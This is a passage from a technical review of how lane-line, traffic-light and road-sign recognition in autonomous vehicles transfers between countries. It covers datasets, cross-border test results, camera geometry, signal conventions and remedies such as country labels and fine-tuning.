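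"White broken" gets the highest score. In Japan, that label allows crossing but can mark either a centre line or a lane line, so the planner needs another source to determine whether to expect oncoming traffic. If "yellow solid" had scored highest, the car would not have overtaken, which is inconvenient but safe. In either case, the low score signals a problem that a confidence threshold of 0.9 would catch.

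On a two-lane road in Japan with a broken white centre line, the Japanese system handles the line correctly. The American system detects the line and gives it a high score because broken white lines are common in its training data. In the United States, this line always separates lanes going the same way, so the planner may treat the oncoming lane as a spare lane for its own direction. A confidence threshold won't catch this error, just as it won't catch confusion between miles and kilometres in speed limits. Oncoming cars, signs or a map could still reveal the mistake, but an empty road at night would offer little help.

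China adds a third meaning. A broken yellow line there can divide opposing traffic, as in the US, but broken yellow lines on both sides of a lane can also reserve it, for example for buses. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a vision-language model for driving, includes a photograph of such a line on a Chinese expressway and six possible meanings. The prompt identifies the country as China. The paper's model chose the correct meaning, while all eight models compared with it answered incorrectly. The developers selected this example to showcase their model, so it doesn't indicate how often the other models fail.

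### What the lane datasets cover

Most of the well-known lane datasets come from the US or China.

| Dataset | Country | Roads | Images | Line type labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | United States | Motorway | 6,408 | Not originally |
| LLAMAS | United States | Motorway | About 100,000 | No |
| BDD100K | United States | City and motorway | 100,000 | Yes |
| OpenLane | United States | City and motorway | About 200,000 | Yes |
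| CULane | China | City and motorway | 133,235 | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Canada | Freight route | 11,142 | Yes, five types |

All three countries use yellow lines between opposing directions and white lines between lanes going the same way. Training a detector on one of these datasets and testing it on another therefore covers no country where centre lines are normally white, such as Germany, Britain or Japan.

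Type labels also vary in detail. The Canadian set has classes for solid white, dashed white, solid yellow and double yellow lines, and for carpool lanes, but none for dashed yellow lines. *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection and Classification in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses type labels that other researchers added to TuSimple, but reduces them to two classes. In the simulated training images, it labels a solid line beside a dashed one as continuous, which loses the rule that only drivers on the dashed side may cross.

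### From the US to Canada and back

In the most informative of the recent experiments, Jiang and colleagues recorded dashcam images along a freight route in four Canadian provinces, then trained and tested two lane detectors on both these images and the TuSimple dataset. One was CLRerNet, a conventional detector that learns all its features from the road images it is trained on. The other was their own design, which takes its image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it.

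The scores are percentages on TuSimple's accuracy measure.

| Training → test | CLRerNet | Detector with DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
| US → US | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| US → Canada | 65.0 | 82.8 |
| Canada → Canada | 86.8 | 92.4 |
| Canada → US | 52.8 | 75.2 |

The US-trained CLRerNet scored 31 points lower in Canada than in the US, and 22 points lower than the same network trained on Canadian images. For the detector with DINOv2 features, these gaps were 12 and 10 points. CLRerNet was slightly better in the US, so anyone choosing between the two by TuSimple score would have picked the one that lost more accuracy in Canada.

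Markings can't explain most of this loss, because Canadian and American lane lines look nearly the same. The camera is a more likely cause. A line X metres to the side of a camera h metres above a flat road appears in the image at an angle of arctan(X/h) from the vertical. For a line 1.8 metres to the side, that angle is about 52 degrees from a car camera 1.4 metres up and 38 degrees from a truck camera 2.3 metres up. A detector that has learned typical line positions and angles from cars would have to handle this change even on the same road. The Canadian images also differ in resolution and annotators, and some were taken in winter.

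These results show that a detector can lose 31 points between two countries with almost the same markings, so a drop of that size elsewhere isn't evidence that foreign markings caused it.

### From Beijing to American motorways

Researchers have more often compared CULane, filmed in Beijing, with TuSimple. *Focus on Local* (2021) tested CULane-trained detectors on TuSimple's test images without further training. *RCLane* (2022) repeated the test with a newer network. All figures are percentages.

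| Network trained on CULane | Accuracy on TuSimple | Predicted lanes that were wrong | Real lanes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.3 | 0.7 | 100 |
| PINet | 36.3 | 48.9 | 89.9 |
| ERFNet with SIM-CycleGAN | 62.6 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| UFNet | 65.5 | 56.8 | 65.5 |
| FOLOLane | 84.4 | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| RCLane | 87.2 | 22.1 | 21.6 |

The columns seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. TuSimple's accuracy is the share of labelled points along the lines that the detector places closely enough, but a lane counts as found only if at least 85% of its points are right. ERFNet could therefore place 63% of the points correctly and still find almost no lanes. Its lines may have been slightly displaced or ended too early, perhaps because the camera was different or the annotators traced lines to a different distance. SCNN seems to have failed differently. It missed every lane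 but made almost no false predictions, so it probably drew hardly any lines.

RCLane's 87% is about nine points below CLRerNet's score on TuSimple when trained on that dataset, but far above the 53% of the CLRerNet that Jiang and colleagues trained in Canada. Based on markings alone, the Canadian-trained detector should have had the easier task. The comparison mixes different networks and training sets, but it suggests that the choice of network and camera can matter more than how closely two countries' markings match.

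Road type also changes. *Multi-level Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection* (2022) set up a benchmark in both directions between TuSimple and CULane, and describes going from TuSimple to CULane as moving from simple scenes to difficult ones. TuSimple shows motorways, while CULane's test set has separate categories for crowded roads, night, shadows, dazzling light, curves, crossroads and roads with no visible line. A detector trained on American motorways could therefore fail in Beijing because it has never seen a traffic jam, and it would fail in Los Angeles for the same reason.

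The benchmark tests adaptation methods that learn from unlabelled images of the target roads. *HD Maps are Lane Detection Generalizers* (2023) used no target images. It generated varied training scenes from the lane markings in detailed digital maps, and its detectors beat several adaptation methods, including the one from the 2022 benchmark, on both datasets. If more varied scenery helps this much, part of the original loss probably came from the surroundings rather than the lines. Both methods also gained more on TuSimple, which has the easier roads, than on CULane.

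### Simulators and three-dimensional tests

*CARLANE* (2022) tests how well lane detectors transfer from simulation to real images. Its three parts are MoLane, which goes from a simulator to a model car at one-eighth scale, TuLane, which goes from a simulator to TuSimple, and MuLane, which combines both targets. For MoLane, *Towards Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) reports 80,000 labelled simulator images and 44,000 unlabelled real ones. Detectors adapted with unlabelled images still missed many more lanes and drew many more false ones than detectors trained with labels from the target. This is a reason for caution about relying on unlabelled images, but it doesn't show how much accuracy detectors lose when they cross a border.

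*GLane3D* (2025) tested detectors that place lane lines in three dimensions. It trained them on OpenLane and tested them on Apollo, a simulated dataset that also has a different camera position and angle. Its own network did better than the earlier ones, but the main score allows errors of up to 1.5 metres, enough to put a line near the middle of a 3.6-metre lane. The paper notes that one older network placed nearby lines badly without this lowering its score.

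Differences in labelling can make such comparisons unworkable. *LanePerf* (2025), a study of how to estimate a detector's accuracy without labels, first tried to use several datasets, but their annotation styles differed too much for consistent comparisons. It switched to subsets of OpenLane, which solved the labelling problem but meant the comparisons were no longer between countries.

### How much of the loss comes from markings

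None of these experiments can put a number on it. The table shows what else changed in each.

| Experiment | Other changes | Centre-line colour |
|---|---|---|
| US to Canada, and back | Camera, resolution, season, annotators | Yellow in both |
| CULane to TuSimple, and back | City or motorway, camera, annotators | Yellow in both |
| CARLANE's TuLane | Simulation to photographs | Depends on the simulated roads |
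| OpenLane to Apollo | Photographs to simulation, camera position | Depends on the simulated roads |

Chinese and American dash lengths differ, so markings may have contributed to the losses between CULane and TuSimple. But in every comparison between real countries, the countries share the same basic colour rule.

Line-type classifiers have not been tested across borders. Jiang and colleagues classified 5,906 annotated lines by comparing their features with stored examples of each type, and got 95% right. Examples from two training clips were enough to find every reserved-lane line, although 8.5% of the lines given that label were something else. This is a promising way to add a foreign marking with few examples, but the stored examples and test lines were all Canadian, and the lines had already been located by hand.

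*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) is the closest thing to a cross-country test of whether models interpret markings correctly. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US, which the researchers gave to vision-language models without telling them the country. On perception questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97% for the US and 16% for Japan. Its score for Japan rose to 82% when the researchers supplied the relevant Japanese rule, so the model had probably detected the important details but misinterpreted them. However, the Japanese questions are mostly about signs, and the benchmark has no separate score for markings.

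The border between Sweden and Norway would make a better test. The two countries have similar roads and winters and both drive on the right, but Swedish centre lines are white and Norwegian ones are yellow. The two-country test suggested earlier for signs would work here, with one team labelling all the images. If a Swedish-trained detector found Norwegian lines as well as a Norwegian-trained one did, yellow paint would not be making them harder to find. Recall for each colour and pattern would then show whether the detector also told the line types apart.

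Testers can isolate the effect of colour even more easily by using software to change the centre lines in existing photographs from white to yellow, leaving everything else unchanged. A road agency could do the same with real paint, taking measurements on the same stretch of road before and after repainting. Neither test would show whether the planner interprets the new colour correctly, so testers should also record whether the system predicts oncoming traffic beyond the line.

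## Traffic lights before or beyond the junction

Traffic lights use the same three colours almost everywhere, but their positions vary. German drivers normally obey a near-side signal, at or close to the stop line before the junction, while American drivers obey a far-side signal, on the other side of the junction. A car developed in one of these countries and used in the other may stop where the light is outside its camera's view, or it may detect several lights and respond to the wrong one. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of signal placement on accuracy, so the reasons for concern come mostly from geometry and from failures in related tests.

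### Where countries put the signal

In the United Nations text of the Vienna Convention that applied until November 2026, Article 23 requires signals at a junction to stand before it or hang above its middle. Countries may repeat them on the far side or at the driver's eye level, but a far-side signal alone doesn't comply. In the American manual, the main signals go beyond the junction and a near-side signal is an extra.

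| Country | Usual position | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Near-side | On a post beside the lane, often with a second signal overhead |
| France | Near-side | A small repeater at eye level on the same post |
| United Kingdom | Both | One signal at the stop line and usually another beyond the junction |
| United States | Far-side | Mostly overhead, sometimes with an extra near-side signal |
| Japan | Far-side | Mostly horizontal heads, vertical in snowy regions |

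The table shows usual practice, but individual junctions differ. Germany, for example, sometimes adds a far-side repeat signal at a wide junction. France's rules for permanent signals are in the sixth part of the *Instruction interministérielle sur la signalisation routière* (2025), from the government's road-safety and transport directorates (DSR/DGITM).

American rules specify how far beyond the stop line signals must stand. Caltrans' *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), from California's edition of the MUTCD, requires at least two main signals for through traffic. At least one, and preferably both, must stand between 40 and 180 feet (12 and 55 metres) beyond the stop line. If the signal has to be further away, the road agency must add another on the near side of the junction. The limit for signals with smaller, 8-inch lamps is 120 feet. The signal must also be within about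 20 degrees left or right of straight ahead, measured from a point 10 feet behind the stop line.

Layouts can differ between American states. The federal version of the chapter, *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals*, recommends far-side positions for all main signals at new installations where traffic approaches at 45 mph or more, on the grounds that far-side overhead signals reduce red-light running. California limits this recommendation to places with a documented pattern of excessive red-light running. The federal rules have also changed since FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD* (2023), with a first revision in December 2025.

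### What the camera sees at the stop line

Suppose a car stops one metre short of the line. Its camera is 1.8 metres behind the front bumper and 1.4 metres above the road, and it points straight ahead. A near-side signal 2.5 metres beyond the line is then 5.3 metres from the lens, while a far-side signal 25 metres beyond the line is 27.8 metres away. If both signals have an overhead lamp 5.5 metres above the road, the lamps appear at these angles above the camera's axis:

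near-side: arctan((5.5 − 1.4) / 5.3) ≈ 38°

far-side: arctan((5.5 − 1.4) / 27.8) ≈ 8°

A typical forward camera might have 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a view 50 degrees wide, narrower than that of the camera in the earlier examples. Its focal length is 960 / tan 25°, or about 2,060 pixels. Its view extends about 15 degrees above its axis, so the far-side lamp is well inside the picture and the near-side lamp is far outside it.

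A lamp on a post beside the lane is only slightly easier for the camera to capture. If it is 5.3 metres ahead and 2.5 metres to the side, it appears arctan(2.5 / 5.3), or about 25 degrees, off the axis, right at the edge of the picture. At that distance the picture reaches only 2.8 metres above the road, so the camera would miss a red lamp 3 metres up. The French repeater is low enough to be in the picture, but it is on the same post and so still at the edge.

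This matters most when the car is waiting. On the approach, the overhead near-side lamp leaves the camera's view when the camera is 15.6 metres away. A car braking for a red light still has about 10 metres to go at that point. The system can store the red state, but the camera can't detect the change to green. A car doing 50 km/h through a green light reaches the stop line less than a second after the lamp leaves view, too late to stop if the light changes. With the far-side signal, the lamp stays in view until the same camera is 9 metres past the stop line.

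A wider lens solves the problem at the stop line but makes distant lamps appear smaller. The table compares three cameras with the same number of pixels. It assumes no lens distortion, which is unrealistic for the widest lens but good enough for a rough comparison.

| Width of view | Focal length | Highest visible angle | Width of a 0.3 m lamp at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | 2,060 px | 15° | 6.2 px |
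| 65° (earlier examples) | 1,500 px | 20° | 4.5 px |
| 120° | 554 px | 44° | 1.7 px |

From the stop line, only the widest camera has the near-side overhead lamp in view, but at 100 metres the lamp is less than two pixels wide in that camera's image. Many cars therefore carry more than one forward camera. Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023), in *aUToLights*, describe a research car in Toronto that combines a wide-angle camera for a wide view with a narrow-angle camera for long range. A manufacturer that has sold cars only in far-side countries may have had little reason to use the wide camera for traffic lights.

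American rules were written for human drivers, but they also suit a narrow camera. The manual measures its 20-degree limit from a point 3 metres behind the stop line, almost exactly where the example car has its lens. At least one main signal must therefore be within the 25 degrees that the 50-degree camera covers on either side. The manual also limits the height of nearby signals. FHWA's *Maximum Mounting Height of Signal Faces* (2009) limits the top of the housing to 21 feet above the road if the signal is 40 feet beyond the stop line, and 24.5 feet if it is 50 feet beyond.

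A camera may not see a signal even within these limits. At the closest and highest permitted position, the top of the signal is 6.4 metres high and 15 metres from the lens, which puts it about 18 degrees above the camera's axis. That is outside the 50-degree camera's view and just inside the 65-degree camera's. Testing a car only at wide American junctions could therefore miss a problem that occurs at small ones.

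### How small the lamp is on the approach

Far-side signals are harder to read from a distance because they are further away. When a car is about 100 metres from a near-side signal, a far-side signal at the same junction would be nearly 125 metres away. With the 50-degree camera, a lamp 0.3 metres wide spans about 6 pixels at 100 metres and 5 at 125.

The American manual specifies how far from the stop line drivers should be able to see the signals. The next table gives the width in pixels of a 0.3-metre lamp in the 50-degree camera's image at those distances.

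| Approach speed | Required view, from stop line | Near-side, 2.5 m beyond line | Far-side, 25 m beyond | Far-side, 55 m beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 82 m | 7.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 45 mph | 140 m | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 60 mph | 218 m | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Placement makes the most difference at low speeds. At 60 mph, the lamp is less than three pixels wide in every position.

Standard detectors have difficulty with objects this small. In *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection*, Müller and Dietmayer (2018) analysed a detector that starts from a grid of candidate boxes and adjusts them to fit objects. They calculated that neighbouring candidates can be at most 1.7 pixels apart to guarantee an overlap of one half with a traffic light 5 pixels wide. The spacing was 8 to 32 pixels in the deeper layers of the network, which are best at recognising objects. They solved this by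 placing several candidates in each grid cell, so that the boxes covered most lights at least 3 pixels wide.

Müller and Dietmayer also found that a small traffic light on its own looks much like a car's rear light, a window pane or a gap in a tree. The detector needs the surroundings to tell them apart, so they combined layers that capture fine detail with layers that cover a large area. Placement could therefore plausibly affect detection as well as visibility. An American signal often has a horizontal arm and the sky around it, while a German post signal is more likely to have shopfronts and parked cars. A network that learned one background may be less certain with the other. Müller and Dietmayer trained and tested only on German images, so their results can't show how large this effect is.

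### Different lamps, arrows and sequences

Most countries arrange signal lamps vertically with red at the top, but Japan and parts of the US, such as Texas, use horizontal heads. The Vienna Convention puts the red lamp of a horizontal head on the left where traffic drives on the right, and on the right where traffic drives on the left. Texas and Japan follow the same pattern, although neither is bound by the treaty.

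At night, an overexposed lamp can look almost white in the image, so a network may rely on which of the three positions is lit. A network trained on horizontal heads in Texas would then classify a Japanese red as green. Flipping training images left to right, which causes trouble with signs, would produce the Japanese order, but it would also turn every left arrow into a right arrow.

Some lights exist in only some countries or mean different things.

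| Light | One meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Red and amber together | About to turn green (Germany, UK) | Not used in the US, France or Japan |
| Flashing green circle | Green is about to end (Austria) | Pedestrians can stop the traffic with a button (British Columbia) |
| Single flashing red | Stop, then go when the way is clear (US junctions) | Do not pass (Vienna Convention, for example at level crossings) |
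| Green arrow beside a red circle | Go that way, but give way to the traffic you join (Vienna Convention) | Go that way, normally with conflicting traffic stopped (US) |
| Flashing yellow arrow | Turn after giving way, usually to oncoming traffic (US) | Pass the red light in that direction after giving way (France) |

The flashing red light is the most dangerous entry because a system trained at American junctions might stop at a European level crossing, see no vehicle in the way and drive on when the light still means it must wait. The Convention lists flashing green only for pedestrians, but Austria also uses it for vehicles, so a label set that follows the Convention would have no entry for Austria's flashing green vehicle light.

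Red and amber together are less of a problem. Under the Convention, the combination doesn't lift the ban on passing, so a classifier that labels it "red" gives the right instruction. Labelling it "yellow" may make an approaching car brake for a light that is about to turn green.

Flashing lights and unfamiliar sequences also affect the software that combines several frames. A simple filter reports whichever state was most common in the last N frames. Wu and colleagues point out that such a filter reports a real change only after about N/2 frames. It may also report a flashing light as "off", because the lamp is dark half the time. Their own system uses a hidden Markov model, which stores the probability that one state will follow another and combines it with the detector's scores. This helps it recognise flashing lights and ignore single misreadings. But if the stored probabilities come from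 a country where red changes directly to green, the model will treat red and amber together as an error. To work abroad, such a system needs the new country's signal sequences as well as pictures of its lights.

The Convention allows signal arrows to be either coloured on black or black on a coloured lamp. German signals use black arrows on red and amber but a green arrow on black, while American arrows are always coloured. If the arrow's stroke is a fifth of the lamp's width, it is about one pixel wide at 100 metres. A black arrow then disappears into the red lamp, which looks like a full red circle that applies to every direction. A car could therefore wait at a red light that applies only to another lane.

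Countdown timers, which are common in India and China, add numbers next to the lamps or in place of one of them. A detector that was not trained on timers may classify red digits as a second red light, or draw one box around the timer and the signal together. *An Indian Roads Dataset for Supported and Suspended Traffic Lights Detection* (Gautam and Kumar, 2022) labels timers as a separate class, so testers can check whether a model mistakes them for lamps. A foreign model without that class needs retraining before it can label timers.

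### Choosing the light that applies

Even when a system reads every lamp correctly, an unfamiliar placement can mislead it about which light its own lane must obey.

A car whose perception system was trained in the US is waiting at a red light in Germany, and its own signal is above the camera's view. The signals for oncoming traffic face away from it, but further down the road it may see the next junction's light, or one at a pedestrian crossing just after the turn. If the system has learned to expect its signal beyond the junction, it will probably follow that light, and when the light turns green, the car may drive off against its own red. This is another case of changed meaning, because a green light beyond the junction can permit a car to enter it in the US but not in Germany, so a confidence threshold won't stop the car.

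A German-trained car in the US may make the opposite mistake and treat the first signal ahead as standing at the stop line, when it is actually across the junction. Under the Convention, drivers at a red light with no stop line must stop level with a near-side signal, but must stop before entering the junction if the signal is in the middle or on the far side. If snow or wear hid the stop line at an American junction, software that always stops level with the signal would stop on the far side of the junction.

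In Britain, a car that has passed a green signal on the near side of a junction still has a repeat of that signal ahead of it on the far side. If the lights change while the car is crossing, a system that treats the repeat as a new signal could brake in the middle of the junction.

Some systems use a light's size in the image to estimate its distance. Wu and colleagues' system does this for lights that aren't in its stored map. It assumes a standard physical size, so it gets the distance wrong for lamps of other sizes. A system that assumes 12-inch lamps would place an 8-inch lamp 60 metres away when it is only 40 metres away. That 20-metre error is nearly the width of the example junction and could put a near-side signal on the far side in the car's model of the road.

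The position of a signal can also help a system choose the right one. On fast American approaches with one overhead signal per through lane, the federal manual recommends centring each signal over its lane, so a system can choose the one straight ahead. Where streets meet at a narrow angle, the manual recommends hoods or slats that hide the lights from drivers on other approaches, which should also hide them from a camera. But a rule such as "choose the light above my lane" won't work in a country that puts one signal on a post for several lanes.

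Arrows painted on the road can also help identify which light applies to the car. *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for German roads that uses them in three steps. It first detects the arrows. A second model then selects those in the car's own lane, based on each arrow's type, size and position in the image. Finally, the system matches the selected arrows to the lights. It pairs a right-turn arrow with a right-turn light if there is one, and otherwise with a plain round light. Close to the stop line, where the car has already driven over the arrows, the system uses the ones it detected earlier.

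The second step, which chooses the relevant arrows, was right 96% of the time on images from the dataset it was trained on. When the team put the system in a car in Karlsruhe, the arrow detector still worked well, but the second step did not. Polley and colleagues attribute this to the new data format. This is plausible because a different camera puts the same arrow at a different place and size in the image. If a change of camera can make this step fail within Germany, a failure abroad doesn't prove that foreign signal placement is to blame.

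Many systems use a stored map of signal positions, covered in a later section, to work out which light applies. Even with a map, the camera can't detect a lamp that is above its field of view.

### Traffic-light datasets by country

*Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field and lists the main public datasets. The table adds Gautam and Kumar's Indian images and each country's usual signal position.

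| Country | Dataset | Images | Labelled lights | Classes | Usual position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | LaRa | 11,179 | 9,168 | 4 | Near-side |
| Germany | DriveU, version 2 | 40,979 | 292,245 | 620 | Near-side |
| Germany | Cityscapes TL++ | 5,000 | Not given | 6 | Near-side |
| United States | LISA | 43,007 | 119,231 | 7 | Far-side |
| United States | Bosch Small Traffic Lights | 13,427 | 24,242 | 15, but 4 in the test | Far-side |
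| United States | WPI | 3,456 | 6,766 | 21 | Far-side |
| China | S²TLD | 5,786 | 14,130 | 5 | Far-side |
| India | Indian Roads Dataset | 3,050 | 8,520, including vehicles | 14, including vehicles | Varies |

The survey's table has no public dataset from Britain, where both positions are common, or from Japan. The datasets also define their classes very differently, which the class counts don't show. DriveU's 620 labels are combinations of colour, arrow, direction, number of lamps and other properties, including whether the light applies to the car. LISA has seven classes, such as "go left" and "warning", and none for red and amber together. Training a model on one of these datasets and testing it on the other usually requires reducing both to red, yellow and green, which removes most of the differences in the previous table.

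French data are especially limited. LaRa comes from a single drive of about nine minutes through Paris, filmed at 640 by 480 pixels, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model handles French signals in general.

At least a dozen systems in the survey used data from more than one country. One from 2014 used private images from the US, Japan and France and reached 96% to 99% accuracy. But the survey gives a range or one score per dataset for these systems, and doesn't report how well a model trained in one country performed in another.

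### Results from Germany, the US and Brazil

Two studies come closer to testing a detector across a border. Polley and colleagues trained a detector on DriveU images from eleven German cities and used it in Karlsruhe. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019) trained one on both DriveU and LISA and tested it on recordings from Vitória, Brazil. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over all classes, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

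| Training | Test | Classes | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveU | DriveU, other images | 20 | 0.61 |
| DriveU | Test drives in Karlsruhe | Colours and arrows | 0.28 |
| DriveU, then Karlsruhe | Another drive in Karlsruhe | Colours and arrows | 0.96 |
| DriveU and LISA | DriveU, other images | 2 | 0.86 |
| DriveU and LISA | LISA, other images | 2 | 0.51 |
| DriveU and LISA | Vitória, Brazil | 2 | 0.55 |

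Polley and colleagues' detector lost more than half its score when tested in Karlsruhe, even though it was also trained on German data. It nearly always got the colours right, but it made false detections, often in scenes without any traffic light, and misread arrows, mostly on distant lights. The test images also came from a different camera than the training data.

Some signals in Karlsruhe had arrows that pointed two ways, such as straight ahead and right, in combinations that the training data lacked. The detector classified them as full circles or as arrows pointing straight ahead. This is the missing-label problem from earlier sections, and it also lowers mAP, because any class that the detector can't output scores zero and counts as much as a common class such as a plain red light. A detector could therefore score 0.28 and still classify most individual lights correctly.

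The team then labelled 9,600 images from its own drives and used 9,000 of them for further training and validation. On the remaining 600, from a separate drive in a different season, the score was 0.96. The additional images both included the missing arrows and came from the car's own camera, so the improvement can't be credited to either difference alone. The result also covers only one city, because the extra training images and the test images all came from Karlsruhe.

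The detector of Possatti and colleagues did slightly better in Brazil, where it had no training data, than on new images from LISA, a dataset it was trained on. This doesn't show that Brazilian signals are easier for it than American ones, because LISA includes night recordings and the Brazilian test used a single avenue. One of the two home scores was above the Brazilian result and the other was below it, so they give no clear baseline for calculating how much performance the detector lost abroad.

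The complete system did better than its detector alone. Because it used a stored map to pick the relevant lights and discard false detections, the team could lower the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. The system then recognised the light correctly from about 93 metres away on average, instead of 84. On the longest drive, it still read a red light as green in 12 of about 1,025 frames, briefly and at a distance. The team tested the system on recorded drives, so it didn't have to drive by its own readings. It also had only two classes, green and everything that should make the car stop, so it wasn't tested on arrows or on red and amber together.

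Scores can differ between datasets by as much as any of these losses, even within one country. Polley and colleagues trained the same type of network on a second German dataset, filmed in Karlsruhe in 2018, and it scored 0.99 there, compared with 0.61 on DriveU. They attribute the higher score to the lights in the Karlsruhe images being close to the car and therefore large. On LISA and the Bosch dataset, most of their networks reached up to 0.95 on validation images split off from the training data, but no more than about 0.65 on images kept separate. Anyone who used the validation score as the home result would find a large loss abroad even if crossing the border had no effect.

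Gautam and Kumar's dataset is the only one here designed to cover two ways of mounting signals: on posts in Chandigarh and over the road in New Delhi. They filmed about 10 kilometres of road in each city with a phone camera and reported 97% accuracy for a classifier on cropped images. They didn't report the cities separately, so the figure doesn't show whether overhead signals are harder to classify. Even separate results couldn't isolate the effect of mounting, because the cities differ in other ways. They also wouldn't show the effect of near-side or far-side placement, because both types of signal can be on either side of a junction.

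British junctions would allow a cleaner test, because many have a near-side and a far-side signal that show the same state to the same lane. Researchers could use software to erase the near-side signal from one copy of a set of photographs and the far-side signal from another. If a model identifies the signal state correctly in the first copy but not the second, it depends on the far-side signal. To separate the effect of placement from that of distance, researchers could compare frames in which the remaining lamp has the same width in pixels. They would need to score frames from the stop line separately, because the near-side signal may already be out of view there.

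## Adapting the model, the map or the road

Engineers can prepare a car for a new country by giving its software the car's location, training its networks on new images or storing a map of local signs and signals. Road agencies can also make traffic control devices easier for cameras to read. The table lists these remedies roughly in the order a manufacturer would try them, starting with the cheapest.

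| Remedy | What it needs | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country label | Position, borders, a sign list per country | Same look, another meaning | Signs the model can't recognise |
| Local photographs | Labelled images | New designs, local cameras and scenery | Rare signs, and possible loss of skill at home |
| Official drawings | A complete, current catalogue | Redrawn, rare and unknown signs | Identical signs with two meanings |
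| Stored map | A survey of every route | Choosing the right traffic light | Changed roads, lamps outside the picture |
| Changes to the road | Public money and years of work | Faint lines, irregular layouts | Most differences between countries |

### Telling the software which country it is in

In 2015, the street-photo platform Mapillary already used separate sign recognisers for different parts of the world. Mapillary's *Traffic Sign Updates* introduced new ones for Australia, Brazil and Canada and updated those for the US and Europe. Each had 75 to 86 classes, and the Australian one could recognise koala crossings. Mapillary ran them on uploaded photographs, whereas a car has to switch recognisers while driving when it crosses a border.

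One network can serve several countries if the software stores which labels each country uses and what each label means there. The entry for "speed limit 50" would be 50 km/h in France and 80 km/h in Britain. This directly solves the problem of signs that look the same but mean different things, because it supplies information that the image lacks and that more photographs couldn't add.

Deleting the labels that a country doesn't use can leave a wrong label with a high probability. Suppose a German-trained network is shown an American object marker, a plain yellow diamond, and gives raw scores of 4 to "priority road", 1 to "dangerous bend" and 0 to "roadworks". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The US has no priority-road sign of this kind, so the software deletes that label and rescales the rest. "Dangerous bend" now has 73%, although the sign doesn't mean that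 either. The software should therefore check how much probability it deleted. If that was 94%, the model probably has no label for the sign.

Near a border, a car and the sign it is reading may be in different countries. A car in Northern Ireland, 40 metres from the border, may read an Irish sign 60 metres ahead. If the software uses the car's position to look up the country, it will interpret a limit of 60 km/h as 60 mph (97 km/h). It should add the distance to the sign to the car's position, then look up the country at that point.

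Remembered limits can cause the same error in the other direction. Suppose the software stores an Irish limit as 60 and looks up the local unit each time it uses the limit. When the car crosses into Northern Ireland, the software reads the 60 as mph, and the limit jumps to 97 km/h before the car has passed a British sign. Storing the unit with the number prevents this.

The position can also be out of date. A car that takes the shuttle train through the Channel Tunnel boards in England and drives off in France, and its last satellite position may still be in England. Software can ignore old positions and look up what a sign means in both countries whenever the car is close to a border or its location is uncertain. The uncertainty matters only if the two meanings differ, in which case the car can ask the driver or make a cautious choice.

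Country is too coarse a category for some devices. The Canadian truck system described earlier looks up its rules by province, and American states have their own sign catalogues and route markers.

### Training on photographs from the new country

A country label doesn't help with a sign that the network can't recognise. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the network on labelled images from the target country. This can teach it redrawn signs and new labels, and it also adapts the network to local scenery and the car's own camera.

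There is no general answer to how many images this takes, but one experiment suggests that a few hundred real photographs, combined with artificial images, can work about as well as several thousand real photographs alone. In *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images*, Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on a mixture of 35,000 artificial images, a small set of real photographs and altered copies of photographs. For China they used 231 photographs, enough to show each of 42 sign classes at least ten times. The detector scored only 0.7 points less than one trained on all 5,905 Chinese photographs without artificial images. For Belgium they used 581 photographs covering 62 classes, and the detector scored 2.6 points more than one trained on all 4,483.

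Ten examples per class is far fewer than the 59 different signs needed to test one class properly, as calculated earlier. For the few signs that matter most, a manufacturer may need more photographs to test the model than to train it.

Fine-tuning can also make a network worse at what it could do before. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce errors on the images it is given. If all those images come from the new country, training does not penalise new mistakes on signs from home.

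Tabelini and colleagues found that a detector's performance depends strongly on which images it trains on last. Detectors trained on real photographs and then on artificial images scored 2 to 7 points lower on real photographs than detectors trained in the opposite order. In Belgium, the detector trained on artificial images last did slightly worse than one trained on real photographs alone.

One precaution against forgetting is to mix images from the source country into the new training set. Another is to leave most of the network unchanged. When Zhao and colleagues adapted the vision-language model LLaVA to road signs for their TS-1M comparison, they trained only a small part that connects its image network to its language model. A manufacturer could store a different version of this part for each country and load the right one at the border. Forgetting would then do no harm because the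 car would still have the home version, but the manufacturer would have to test each version separately.

### TSCLIP: mixing old weights with new ones

TSCLIP, the adapted version of CLIP whose scores abroad appeared earlier, deals with forgetting by repeatedly pulling the weights back towards their original values. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, so its original weights contain general knowledge that a narrow set of road signs could erase. Zhao and colleagues proceed as follows:

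1. They write texts for every sign class. Each text describes the sign's pattern, colour, lettering and shape, the place where it might stand and the quality of the photograph, then names the sign and states its rule. A text might read "a blurred photo of a round white sign with a red border and the number 50, beside a city street; speed limit 50, do not drive faster than 50 km/h".
2. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, z for the image and t for the text. It measures how well they match by the angle between them: similarity = (z · t) / (|z| |t|). To recognise a sign, it picks the class whose text has the highest similarity.
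3. The researchers train the network for one epoch, meaning one pass through the training images, so that images move closer to their own texts and away from the others.
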